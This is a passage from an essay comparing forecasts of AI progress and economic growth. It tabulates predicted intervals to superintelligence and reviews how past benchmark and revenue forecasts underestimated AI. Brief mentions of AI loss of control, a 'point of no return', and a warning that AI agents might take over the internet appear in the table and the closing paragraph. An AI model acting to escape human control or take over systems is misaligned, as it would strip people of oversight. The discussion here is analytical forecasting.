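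The disagreement with slower forecasts matters far more. In the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, so output doesn't end the gap by then. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% in total to American output over ten years. His estimate assumes that AI can profitably do only about 5% of the work in the economy within the decade, so it doesn't cover the case where AI becomes able to do most office jobs. Forecasts that seem to disagree about growth are often based on different assumptions about AI.

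AI companies' revenue gives another crude estimate. In December 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that it was growing about 4.1-fold a year. Starting from the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026, sales growing at that rate would pass $6 trillion, about 5% of world output, in mid-2029. If sales only doubled each year, they would reach that level in mid-2032. Every earlier industry that grew so quickly eventually slowed down, and AI could change many jobs at a much lower level of revenue if it stayed cheap. Still, the calculation suggests that an ordinary economy can't coexist with ten years of growth at present rates.

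### The intervals side by side

The table gives each forecast's own start and end. A median in italics is interpolated from the forecaster's other figures.

| Forecast | Start | End | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, diffusion | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI doing half of them | 10 years | 25% within 3 years |
| Same, superhuman AI | Same | AI above the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years | 25% within 1 year, 75% within 10 |
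| Same, loss of control | Same | Point of no return | 10 years | 25% within 3 years, 75% within 50 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | *just over 2 years* | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Kokotajlo's inputs to the model | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 1 year | 1.75 years with one of Lifland's inputs |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, at 65% of the scenario's pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | about 1.5 years | about 1.3 years at 75% |
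| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The date of the forecast | Top-expert-dominating AI | close to 14 months | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines better at every task | Machines vastly better at all professions | *over 20 years* | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Fast growth forecasts | 2026 | Growth above 5% a year | 5 to 7 years | no end by 2075 on Jones and Tonetti's slow path |

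The longest and shortest medians are partly forecasts of different things. Lifland's two years cover only the most capable stretch of AI development, and he assumes that nobody slows it down. Alexander's ten years include delays caused by lawyers, regulators and office managers. Both could be right, in which case superintelligence would usually arrive while most offices were still adopting earlier AI systems.

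Forecasters still disagree. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI takes more than ten years to pass the top geniuses after AGI, and about half of the researchers in 2022 seem to have expected more than twenty. Under the November forecast, a gap that long is unlikely unless companies slow down.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can score these forecasts yet because none of the intervals has ended, but there is now a track record for shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened.

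| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
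| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Growth and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the people he was compared with, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

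He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate that began in 2024 or return to the older trend, so his predictions fell halfway between the two. He also misread benchmark scores. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected it to reach only about 12%.

Most of the median predictions in a survey about AI progress in 2025 were close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the best AI got 40.7%. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. The big miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%. One year is easier to forecast than two, and people who volunteer for a survey like this probably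 follow AI closely. But where their predictions were noticeably off, they had again underestimated AI.

Most revenue forecasts were also too low. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly fast, projected that the leading company's revenue would reach an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd thinks his own prediction of $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of the year might turn out too high.

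Forecasters did much better on social effects, but this was an easy test. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kapoor and Narayanan would all have predicted a normal economy in 2026, for quite different reasons, so we can infer little from it about who will be right in 2030. The share of work tasks done with AI is the closest thing to a harder test. Todd found that most people had again guessed too low, though the actual share, 5.7%, was still within his own range.

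If the same pattern continues, AI will pass each milestone earlier than most surveys suggest, while its effects on jobs and output stay close to expectations for a few more years. The gap would then start earlier, and world-destabilising AI would also arrive earlier. The gap would be longer if diffusion ends it first, because it would have started earlier, but shorter if world-destabilising AI ends it first, because progress after the start would be faster.

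Company leaders were the main group who erred towards optimism, and only slightly. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which under this rule would mean between March 2027 and September 2029. The rule may not apply to his warning, since he was describing a danger rather than promising a product, but even September 2029 is well before Alexander's median date for AGI.
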